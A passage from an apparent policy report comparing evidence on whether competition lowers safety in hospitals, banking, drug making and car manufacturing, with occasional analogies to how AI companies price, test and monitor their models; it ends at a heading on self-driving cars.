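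Better management could explain why competition for planned operations helped emergency patients. *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures and Indentification Strategies* (Mordoh, 2011) describes a study by Bloom and colleagues that scored English hospitals on management practices such as tracking performance and rewarding good work. Governments avoid closing hospitals where they hold parliamentary seats by a small majority, which gave the researchers a reason unrelated to quality for some areas to have more hospitals. Three extra rivals raised a hospital's management score by more than one standard deviation, an improvement associated with 6% fewer heart-attack deaths.

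### The profit on each patient

The two reforms suggest that competition is more dangerous when prices are not fixed. A hospital that negotiates its price can win a contract by offering a discount, then fund the discount by cutting quality where the purchaser cannot see it. If the price is fixed, the hospital has to attract patients in some other way.

But a fixed price rewards quality only if the price exceeds the cost of treatment. Suppose an improvement costs a hospital £200,000 a year and attracts 100 more patients. The hospital gains £100,000 if it makes £3,000 on each of them, but loses £100,000 if it makes £1,000. If it loses money on every patient, attracting more of them adds to the loss.

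Later evidence from England fits this account. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a systematic review, describes a study of planned operations after the 2006 reform. Where hospitals had more rivals, the quality of hip and knee replacements fell and waits grew longer. The researchers found no effect for heart bypasses. They attributed these results to fixed prices, which left hospitals with larger losses on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses.

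American studies show no simple contrast between fixed and negotiated prices. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices. Kessler and McClellan found that by the 1990s its heart-attack patients were more likely to survive in competitive markets. Gowrisankaran and Town found the opposite in California, and suggested that Medicare was paying hospitals there too little. They also found that competition for patients of private health plans, which negotiate prices, reduced deaths. So competition does not always lower quality when prices are negotiated, perhaps because some purchasers judge quality better than others.

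### Objections to the English studies

The British prime minister cited Cooper and colleagues' study in support of a bill to extend competition in the health service. A group led by the public health researcher Allyson Pollock attacked the study in *The Lancet*. In Queen Mary University of London's *Government claim that patient choice improves healthcare is based on flawed research*, Pollock argued that the study had found a statistical association, not a cause. Her group also doubted that many patients had chosen their hospital, and thought the spread of angioplasty, a procedure that reopens blocked arteries, might explain the fall in deaths.

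Bloom, Cooper and colleagues replied to their critics in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*. They pointed out that hospitals with shorter waits and lower death rates had drawn patients from further away after the reform, and that fear of losing patients can change a hospital's behaviour even if few leave. Allowing for angioplasty did not remove the effect. They also noted that Propper and colleagues had used similar methods and data to show that price competition increased deaths, so the method does not automatically produce results that favour competition.

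That reply deals well with Pollock's objections, but others are harder to answer. Mordoh notes that nobody has shown how competition for planned operations improves emergency care. Heart-attack deaths are also a weak guide to the rest of a hospital's work. Cooper and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between heart-attack mortality and overall hospital mortality, so the first accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the second.

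The timing is also in doubt. *Patient choice and the effects of hospital market structure on mortality*, a University of York research paper, found that hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates for heart attacks and hip fractures in 2002. The gap then narrowed, but it began narrowing before patients gained the right to choose their hospital.

*Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) used data up to 2010 and allowed for different types of heart attack and stroke, some of which are much deadlier than others. It found that the reform had no statistically significant effect on deaths from either condition. The death rate after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, but the confidence interval ran from almost zero to 1.22 points. The evidence that the 2006 reform saved lives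 is therefore weaker than the first studies suggested, though there is little sign that it left emergency patients worse off.

These studies mostly concern rivalry among existing hospitals, since private hospitals and clinics still treated only 4% of public patients having planned care in 2010. In *Does Competition from Private Surgical Centres Improve Public Hospitals’ Performance?*, Cooper, Gibbons and Skellern studied entry directly by comparing public hospitals near new private surgical centres with similar ones elsewhere. Those near a new centre cut the time patients spent in hospital before surgery. But the new centres took healthier patients and left the public hospitals with sicker ones, which would make a public hospital's safety record look worse even if its care had not changed.

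### Do protected profits keep banks careful?

A bank takes more risk when it lends to people who may not repay or holds less capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In the United States, deposit insurance repays most savers if their bank fails, so they have little reason to avoid a reckless one.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that protection from competition had kept American banks careful. A bank that fails loses its licence and the future profits that come with it, so a valuable licence gives it a reason to avoid risk. When states relaxed their limits on branches and acquisitions, competition made licences less valuable. Keeley found that banks with a higher market value relative to their assets held more capital. They also paid less interest on large deposits that insurance did not fully cover, a sign that investors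 considered them safer.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that competition could make banks safer by lowering the interest rates they charge borrowers. A business that must pay 12% interest has more reason to gamble on a risky project than one that pays 6%, so lower rates make borrowers more cautious and more likely to repay.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two ideas in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* Lower interest rates reduce defaults, but they also reduce the income from loans that are repaid, which banks use to cover their losses on the others. The table gives an invented example, which assumes that defaults triple in a bad year and that defaulting borrowers repay nothing, and leaves out the bank's other costs.

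| Interest rate on loans | Defaults in a normal year | Defaults in a bad year | Bank's loss in a bad year, per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 12% | $3.20 |
| 6% | 2% | 6% | $0.36 |
| 3% | 1.5% | 4.5% | $1.64 |

The first fall in interest rates makes the bank much safer because defaults halve. The next fall makes it less safe because defaults drop only a little while the bank loses half its interest income. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, the risk of bank failure can likewise fall and then rise as the number of banks grows.

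### What happened when banks faced new rivals

Studies of American bank deregulation disagree about its effect on risk. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998), in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency*, found that banks' loan losses fell after states allowed them to open branches anywhere within the state. This seems to be mainly because better banks grew by taking business from worse ones, which can make an industry safer without making any one bank more careful. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, found that as states admitted banks from other states at different times, the banks more exposed to the newcomers became less profitable and took more risk.

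The closest test of how incumbents respond to entry comes from nineteenth-century banking in the United States. Founding a national bank required twice as much capital in a town of just over 6,000 people as in a smaller one. Existing banks were exempt from the higher requirement when their town grew past that size, so the rule protected them from entrants without otherwise changing their position. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) found that banks in towns where entry remained easier lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail. Federal deposit insurance did not yet exist, so it cannot explain the result.

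In *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) found some support for a curved relationship between competition and risk-taking among Spanish banks, but the result depended on how they measured competition. Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* and found almost no average effect of competition on stability. Opposite effects in different markets could cancel out in that average, and many of the estimates did not come from reforms. The studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Carlson and colleagues deserve more weight on the effect of entry, and both found that entry made banks take more risk.

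### How far this applies to AI companies

AI companies set their own prices, so their market is closer to the English hospital market of the 1990s than to the one after 2006. A developer that has to match a challenger's low prices could protect the qualities customers can compare, such as speed and benchmark scores, and save money on tests for rare failures. The hip and knee results suggest that the size of the price cut matters. An incumbent that still earns a good margin on each customer has much more reason to compete on reliability than one that barely covers its costs.

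Deposit insurance has no close match in AI, because investors in an AI company lose their money if it fails. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so its shareholders, like those of an insured bank, would not pay for all the harm a disaster caused. Bank failures also hurt people who never dealt with the bank, so they are a better comparison for harm to outsiders than hospital deaths, where the victims are the hospital's own patients.

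English public hospitals have no shareholders. Their managers could not keep the profit from a successful risk, and the government sometimes removed managers for poor results. Managers of AI companies often own shares, so they have more to gain from taking risks.

Hospitals and most of the banks in these studies also served local markets, so researchers could compare places where competition rose with places it had barely reached. When Moonshot releases a cheap model, OpenAI's customers in most countries can use it the same day, so researchers have no similar group of unaffected customers for comparison.

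## Drug makers: races to discover and price competition in generics

Drug companies compete in two ways. They race to be first with a new treatment, because a patent lets the winner charge a high price for years. Once the patent runs out, other companies can sell copies, called generics, and buyers mostly choose the cheapest. The race tempts companies to hurry, which is dangerous mainly in research and trials, before a drug goes on sale. Price competition tempts them to save money, and the danger from that is mainly in the factory afterwards.

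### Races to publish protein structures

Some of the best measurements of how a race affects quality come from laboratories that study proteins. Drug companies often design a drug to fit a particular protein, so they need to know its shape. Scientists usually find it by growing crystals of the protein, taking X-ray measurements and building a three-dimensional model. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 newly discovered protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, to see whether fear of losing this race made the work worse.

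They first estimated each structure's potential, meaning how often other scientists would probably cite it. The estimate used only facts a scientist would know before starting, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The table compares structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

| | How Hill and Stein measured it | High-potential structures compared with low-potential ones |
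|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether a second team had already submitted the same structure when the first team's came out | About 10% faced such a race, instead of 6% |
| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the structure | About two and a half months faster, out of 22 |
| Quality | An index of three technical scores | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

The quality index combines the level of detail in the X-ray data, the model's fit to data the scientist had set aside, and the number of unrealistic angles in the model. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen high-potential structure would score worse than a randomly chosen low-potential one about 69% of the time.

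The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein allowed for the proteins' size and complexity, which could make important proteins harder to work out. They also studied structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. They spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. High-potential structures were worse in both groups, but the gap was 0.4 standard deviations wider among the other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute that difference to competition and consider it a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups may also care about being first.

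They then asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that a rival was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. So they cut their planned time much more than their planned checking. An AI company might similarly shorten its testing period without cutting its safety staff. But the biologists may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks.

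Poor structures are expensive to fix because producing a better one usually requires starting again with new crystals. Hill and Stein estimate that racing has cost the field $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, based on 19,000 to 55,000 repeated structures at $80,000 to $160,000 each. The top of the range is hard to believe because it includes about 34,000 repeats that did not improve on the original. The repeats eventually recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took three years on average.

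This research happens long before anyone takes a drug. By one published standard, about 35% of the protein structures from outside the genomics groups were not detailed enough for designing drugs, so racing could delay a treatment. But a structure that lacks detail does not injure a patient, so these results measure the quality of research rather than the safety of medicines.

Structural biologists once had a custom that limited racing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish the work without competing. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Some journals now try to reduce the reward for being first by promising not to judge a paper less favorably because a rival has just published the same result.

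### How approval changes the race

A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through extensive clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective. This rule applies to all competitors, as certification does for aircraft makers. Suppose a proper trial takes three years and a careless one takes one. Without the rule, a company that ran the careless trial would gain two years of sales over a careful rival. With the rule, it gains nothing if the FDA rejects the trial, and the careful company has less reason to cut its own trial short. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when they have tested a model enough, so in this respect they are closer to the structural biologists than to drug companies.

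Even when drugs need approval, companies can still race to recruit patients and finish their trials, which can lead to mistakes. Hill and Stein mention AstraZeneca's trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, in which the company accidentally gave some volunteers half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure. But that pressure came from the pandemic as well as from rival vaccines. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh's study did not measure safety, so it does not settle the question either.

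### Vioxx and Celebrex

The rule also protects patients only from dangers that the trials test for. In the 1990s, drug companies raced to develop a painkiller that would not damage the stomach, as older drugs such as naproxen can. Merck produced Vioxx, and Pfizer and Pharmacia sold a close rival, Celebrex. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* reports that Merck sought approval with trials of about 5,000 patients and had designed none of those trials to examine heart attacks. This is weak evidence that the race made Merck careless, since it is hard to know in advance which side effects to look for.

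There is stronger evidence that Merck later played down the danger. A larger trial, VIGOR, found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen. In March 2000 Merck told its patent lawyers that the way Vioxx relieved pain might also raise cardiovascular risk, according to California Healthline's *Merck Considered Reformulation of Vioxx To Address Safety Risks*. Yet the company publicly announced that it had confirmed the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*. In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its advertising minimised the trial's heart findings, in a letter quoted in Saunders Lawyers' *Recall Timeline*. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

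Berman (2021) concludes from internal e-mails that Merck knew of the risk while it promoted the drug, and that the FDA's outside advisers avoided the issue when they met in February 2001. A reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* defends Merck, pointing out that the company presented the trial's later data publicly at that meeting and that some of its critics were working for lawyers suing it.

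One document suggests that rivalry affected Merck's behaviour. Edward Scolnick, its head of research, wanted more data before presenting the VIGOR results, so that people would see the heart problem as an effect of all drugs of this type and not only of Vioxx. If Celebrex shared the risk, patients would have no reason to switch to it. Without a close competitor, Merck would have had less to gain from presenting the problem this way.

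But the desire for profit could explain most of what Merck did. If Vioxx had been the only drug of its kind, news of heart attacks would still have sent some patients back to naproxen. Notes examined by NPR (2005) on which doctors to court with speaking fees show how much Merck wanted sales, but a company without rivals would have wanted them too. A close rival does give a company more to lose. If a warning would drive away a fifth of a lone seller's customers but half the customers of a seller whose drug has a good substitute, the second seller has more reason to make a safe drug and also more reason to hide a danger it has already found. The reputation models leave out a firm's efforts to stop customers from learning the truth.

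Celebrex's makers also misled doctors, in their case about the drug's main selling point, that it was gentler on the stomach. They presented only the first six months of a year-long study, and the full results were less favorable.

The rivalry may also have helped to expose the dangers of Vioxx, because researchers could compare it with Celebrex. A study by the FDA and the health care company Kaiser Permanente linked high doses of Vioxx to heart attacks and found a lower risk with Celebrex, according to Citeline's *FDA/Kaiser Study Questions Merck's Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety*. An earlier study, paid for by Merck, found a raised risk even at some moderate doses. Taipei Times (2004) reports that Merck disputed the result and that the name of a company epidemiologist disappeared from the paper before publication. Competition did not stop Merck from playing down the danger, but this case does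 not show whether Merck would have been more open without a rival.

### Recalls of generic drugs

Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a generic drug maker has had to show only that its version is equivalent to the original, without repeating the long clinical trials. The FDA also sets rules for factories, but these leave many decisions to managers. For example, a company must train its workers but can choose how thoroughly.

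In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) tested whether competition affects how companies use that freedom. They measured competition with the FDA's list of approved drugs and compared it with 939 recalls by 64 firms from 2002 to 2014. According to Roddel's summary of the results in *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health* (2018), when competition was stronger, there were more recalls for faults that could kill or injure patients, but fewer for minor problems such as small labelling mistakes.

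If competition had only made manufacturing worse, both serious and minor recalls should have increased. Managers have little choice about recalling a drug that might kill someone, but they can often decide whether a small fault justifies a recall. The fall in minor recalls therefore suggests that companies under competitive pressure did not disclose some faults.

The total number of recalls can be misleading. Suppose a company has 10 serious faults and 20 minor ones in a year, and issues a recall for each. Then a price war begins, and the company spends less on quality. Its faults rise to 12 serious and 24 minor, but it now issues recalls for only half of the minor ones. Total faults have risen from 30 to 36, but recalls have fallen from 30 to 24. Ranking AI companies by the number of incidents they disclose could be misleading in the same way.

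Concealment is one possible explanation. Another is that competition might improve the quality pharmacists can see, such as accurate labelling, while hidden quality, such as the purity of ingredients, gets worse. Recall counts cannot separate these explanations, because they combine how often faults occur, how often someone finds them and what managers then decide. They also do not measure how many patients a fault harmed. Drugs with many competing versions may differ in other ways, such as age, so the link with severe recalls does not prove that competition caused them.

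There is more direct evidence that some drug makers hide faults. Japan's government had long encouraged the use of generics. In December 2020, an ingredient of a sleeping drug was found in an antifungal medicine, and investigations then revealed that other companies had tampered with quality tests, as *Influence of generic drug supply restrictions on quetiapine tablet dispensing ratio* describes. These cases do not show how often companies would have hidden faults if they had faced fewer competitors.

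### Low prices and shortages

Poor manufacturing can also harm patients by leaving them without a drug. *Drug Shortages* (2019), by a task force led by the FDA, examined 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. For 62% of them, the shortage followed a manufacturing or quality problem.

The task force blamed low profits for many of these problems. It concluded that for 86 of the drugs, makers may have had too little financial reason to keep selling them or to invest in reliable production. Revenue from these drugs had been falling by 12.9% a year before the shortage, compared with 3.3% for similar drugs that did not run short. Their prices had been falling by 2.5% a year, while prices of the similar drugs rose by 2.9%. Some contracts let large buying groups drop a supplier as soon as another company offered a lower price.

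But many generic drugs have very few makers. The report cites research that found only one manufacturer in 40% of generic markets, and a median of two. Low prices can drive companies out until one or two remain, and those may still earn too little to modernise their factories. Many other companies hold approvals they do not use, and the possibility of their return may help keep prices down. Counting sellers alone would therefore make competition in these markets look weak, even where the pressure on prices was severe.

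Having so few suppliers also makes safety rules harder to enforce. *Poisoned Pills* (Clark-Joseph, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, includes an article by the physicians Schulman and Kellermann that gives two examples. In 2023, a factory in India that was one of only two supplying the United States with the cancer drug cisplatin failed an FDA inspection, and a shortage of several months followed. Fifteen years earlier, contaminated heparin from China had been linked to 238 American deaths. When the FDA became stricter with foreign factories in response, more than 200 medicines ran short, and the agency began to put avoiding shortages ahead of safety. It sometimes let companies ship drugs from factories whose exports it had banned. An extra supplier could therefore make patients safer by letting the regulator close a bad factory with less risk of a shortage.

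Shortages have other causes too. *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) attributes 42% of new shortages from 2022 to 2024 to quality problems or manufacturing delays, and 32% to rising demand.

### Recent studies of generic quality

Companies have some control over recalls, so later research has looked for measures they cannot influence as easily. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) describes a study that used reports of patients who died, went to hospital or suffered other serious harm after taking a drug. It compared generics made in India with American-made versions that had the same active ingredient and form. The Indian versions had 54% more of these reports, a difference that came mainly from older drugs. One of the researchers, quoted by the Kelley School of Business, said that competition to hold down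 costs intensifies as drugs age and get cheaper.

Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025) reports that the study covered more than 2,400 drugs sold between 2009 and 2018, and that India's largest drug industry group attacked it. A report of harm does not prove that the drug caused it, and some companies may pass on more reports than others. The result is also mainly about where companies make drugs, and a drug's age is only a rough guide to how hard its makers compete.

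Differences in inspection may explain part of the gap, because a common rule is much weaker if companies know when someone will check. The FDA has usually inspected American factories with little or no warning, but has given Indian ones weeks or months to prepare. When it began to visit some Indian factories unannounced, the odds of the worst inspection result were about three and a half times as high as when the same factories had advance notice.

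Laboratory tests avoid the problem of unreliable reports. Clark-Joseph's company, Valisure, tested 25 essential medicines from wholesalers, covering 359 combinations of drug and supplier. Of these, 72% received a green rating, meaning no quality concerns, and 15% received a red one, meaning major concerns. Valisure sells testing, so it gains if buyers worry about quality, but other laboratories confirmed the results for the red group.

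Valisure found no link between price and quality. *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers* supports the same conclusion for medicines collected in three African countries. Generics made in Nigeria, Kenya, India and China sold at similar prices, but the share that failed to meet standards ranged from 15% to 29%.

These findings complicate the claim that low prices cause poor quality. If low prices made good manufacturing impossible, the cheapest versions of a drug should be the worst, and they don't seem to be. Competition could still reduce quality at every price, because a maker that spends more on its factory cannot charge more for quality that buyers do not see. Higher prices alone might not fix this, because a patient whose generic blood pressure pill is too weak may never find out.

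### If buyers could see quality

Buyers have very little information about which factory made a drug, according to the FDA's *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality*. RAPS's *FDA proposes to rate pharmaceutical manufacturing* reports that many also assume FDA approval guarantees every kind of quality. If so, a minimum standard can weaken competition on quality above that minimum, because buyers think approved drugs don't differ in quality.

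Ball and colleagues ran an experiment to test how quality ratings on drug labels might affect choices between versions of a drug. The thousands of consumers and pharmacists who took part strongly preferred American drugs to Indian and Chinese ones when they saw only the country of manufacture, but preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American one when they also saw a rating. The choices were hypothetical, and in practice a pharmacy or buying group often decides which version a patient gets. At least one real buyer, Kaiser Permanente, does consider quality and will not buy certain generics without independent testing.

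The FDA has begun to score factories on how well they manage quality, but the scheme is voluntary, and only nine factories took part in 2024. Their average scores across five areas ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 out of 5, which suggests large differences even among companies willing to be examined. The published results identify each factory only by a letter, so hospitals cannot use them to choose a supplier. In February 2026 the agency offered places to nine more factories, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Announces Third Year of Voluntary Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Prototype Assessment* (2026).

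Companies that run the same open-weight AI model for customers are in a similar position to generic drug makers. A customer can compare the AI companies' prices and speed in an afternoon, but will find it much harder to learn whether one of them saves money by monitoring less for misuse.

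## Car makers: crash ratings, cheap imports and self-driving cars

Car buyers, like pharmacists choosing between generics, cannot judge most of a product's safety by looking at it. A seat belt that will hold in a crash looks much like one that will tear. Drug buyers still have no equivalent of crash ratings, but American car buyers have had published crash-test results for named models since the late 1970s. Before then, a car maker that wanted to sell safety had to persuade customers by itself.

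### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

In September 1955 Ford began advertising its 1956 models as safer in a crash. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed the driver's impact were standard, while seat belts and padding cost $25 extra. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to about $22 million and set aside a third of it for safety. General Motors, which had about half the market, had earlier decided not to offer seat belts, but by late autumn it was offering them too.

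Ford dropped the safety theme early in 1956, after GM's Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales. The usual view, given in The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements (*1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*), is that the campaign did not increase sales and that the industry learned from it that "Safety doesn't sell."

Ronan disputes this. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Buyers ordered padding with 45% of new Fords and belts with 11% to 14%. By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford underestimated demand for belts and ran short of them.

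These figures show that many Ford buyers would pay for safety, but not that safety won customers from GM. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its cars, so Ford might have lost market share without the campaign. In a survey, 14% of Ford buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing the car, but that figure came from Robert McNamara, the executive who had championed the campaign.

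*The Greatest Show of Love* (University of Illinois Archives, 2022) notes that the reasons Ford stopped promoting safety are still debated. One explanation, which Ronan takes from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, is that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off driving. GM had the most to lose if people bought fewer cars overall. A market leader may therefore try to stop rivals from competing on safety, even if it matches their safety features in the meantime.

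The campaign also drew new companies into making belts, and by one count the number of makers rose from about 8 to 125. Competition had put belts into cars, but customers could not tell good belts from bad ones. When the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands early in 1956, 26 failed to meet minimum standards, including belts offered as an option on new Chevrolets.

### Did buyers or regulators bring in airbags?

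GM built about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then stopped and blamed weak demand. But its officials acknowledged that the company had done too little to promote them. Airbags returned in the late 1980s, and by 1992 more than half of new cars had at least one.

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, attribute this growth to buyers, who became more willing to pay for airbags as they heard from friends and the media how the bags had worked in real crashes. Car makers responded to that demand.

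Regulation also played a part. A federal rule phased in from the 1987 models required automatic protection for people in the front seats, but let car makers use automatic seat belts instead of airbags. In 1991 Congress passed a law that made airbags compulsory later in the decade. Demand helps to explain why many car makers chose airbags before they had to, though some may simply have expected the law to change.

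Selling more safety equipment does not always prevent more injuries. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, even though safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have them. They suggest that drivers used the extra protection to travel faster. Other researchers credit airbags with part of the long fall in American road deaths, so the question is not settled. But a business that buys an AI model with better safeguards might likewise trust it with riskier work.

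### What crash ratings changed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, began its own crash tests in 1995. In 2012 it added a "small overlap" test, in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. No federal rule required cars to pass this test, so the effect of the ratings is easier to separate from that of regulation than in the case of airbags.

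Subaru, Volkswagen, Nissan and Ford all changed car designs without waiting for a new model year, so *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012) advised shoppers to check when a car was built. The Ford Fusion's rating, for example, applied only to cars built from January 2013.

Good ratings also brought in customers. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* surveyed dealers about their sales in the week before and the week after the results came out. The table includes an earlier survey of Volvo dealers.

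| Model | Result in the test | Change in the model's sales | Change in the brand's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60 | Good | +41% | +18% |
| Subaru Forester | Good | +14% | +11% |
| Jeep Patriot | Poor | −2% | +1% |

IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* offers limited evidence for its president's conclusion that "safety sells." The figures cover only two weeks and come from dealers who chose to report them, and the institute was assessing its own programme. They also suggest that dealers gained customers after a good rating but lost very few after a bad one, so a company that expected to score badly would have little reason to worry.

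The ratings reflect real differences in safety. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* compared driver deaths in frontal crashes of all kinds, allowing for the type and weight of the vehicle and the kind of driver. Drivers of cars rated marginal were 5% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 12% for cars rated good. Almost all the benefit therefore came from raising cars from poor to acceptable, and very little from the final step to good, the rating most useful to car makers in advertising.

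Safer designs take a long time to reach most drivers because people keep their old cars. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* reports that six years after the small overlap test began, only 14% of vehicles on American roads had a good rating in it. For an older test, 64% had a good rating after 23 years. An AI company, by contrast, can update a model in a day for all its customers except those who run their own copies of an open-weight version.

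Car makers can also design cars to do well in crash tests rather than to protect people in real crashes. The government's five-star ratings rely on a frontal crash at 35 miles per hour, but *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* notes that about 98% of frontal crashes in the United States happen at lower speeds. A simulation suggested that testing at a slower speed could prevent more serious injuries. The small overlap test had a similar weakness, because at first it covered only the driver's side. In 2016 the institute tried it on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there too.

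### The Pinto

Nobody published ratings for fuel tanks when Ford designed the Pinto, a small car meant to compete with imports such as the Volkswagen Beetle. Ford wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger was severely burned.

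In the case that followed, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal described the Pinto as a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering. Because of the styling, Ford put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. Ford also left out reinforcing parts that it used in all its overseas cars. Ford's crash test at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank, so the car could not have met the 20-mile-per-hour standard that federal regulators had proposed.

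The best-known account, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), is harsher. It blamed competition from Volkswagen for Ford's rush to produce the Pinto and estimated at least 500 burn deaths. It also made famous a memo that seemed to show Ford weighing its customers' lives against the cost of a repair. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz later challenged this version. According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, Ford wrote the memo for regulators, and it covered rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end crashes in Pintos. Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths from fires after rear-end crashes by mid-1977. The Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, although it did worse than average in rear-end fires.

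The court's account should also be read with some care, because an appeals court resolves conflicts in the evidence in favour of the side that won at trial. But Schwartz's criticisms do not refute the main engineering facts. The tank was in a vulnerable position, and Ford knew from its own tests that it could leak.

Competition from imports explains part of this, because it gave Ford a reason to hurry and to keep the car light and cheap. Ford was one of the largest car makers in the world, but in small cars it was a challenger trying to catch up. European and Japanese makers preferred to put the tank above the axle in cars of this size, though, so Ford did not need to choose a dangerous design to match its rivals. The court attributed Ford's choice to styling.

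Ford had advertised seat belts in 1956. Buyers could see a seat belt in the showroom, but they had no way to find out what would happen to a Pinto's fuel tank in a rear-end crash. This fits the idea that competition rewards safety only when buyers can see it, although two episodes at one company, more than a decade apart, are not enough to prove it.

### When customers want a lenient inspector

Sometimes customers can see what they are getting and would prefer less protection for other people. New York requires regular tests of cars' emissions systems and licenses private garages to do them. A driver whose car fails may face an expensive repair, while the benefit of cleaner air goes mostly to everyone else. The garage wants to keep the driver's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next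 year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, which means that about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first nearby station had roughly three times the average effect.

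Two checks suggest that cheating explains the result. The pass rate rose with competition only for cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Stations that inspected only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations lead this "race to the bottom". For each extra rival, a new station's pass rate rose about four times as much as an established one's. But where they had no rivals, new stations were stricter, with a pass rate almost one percentage point lower. By these estimates, a new station becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five rivals nearby. The average was 1.6, so the typical new station was still stricter than the established ones.

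The effects are much larger where competition is new. In Chile, the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to study what happened when the government let in another company. The chance of passing at an incumbent's station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The share of cars failing the emissions part of the inspection fell from about 10% to 5%, and local air pollution rose by about 20%. They found no measurable effect on accidents, perhaps because drivers notice bad brakes and repair them anyway.

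The change was greatest where the incumbent had been a monopoly, and further entrants made little difference. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had competitors within driving distance. The pattern also resembles the race models, in which most of the loss in safety comes from the first rival. The Chilean incumbents started passing more cars at least six months before the new station opened, apparently to gain a reputation for leniency.

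In both places the authorities set the price of an inspection, which encouraged inspectors to compete by offering the leniency customers wanted. Fixed prices may similarly have encouraged English hospitals to compete on quality.

### Leaders and followers in self-driving cars

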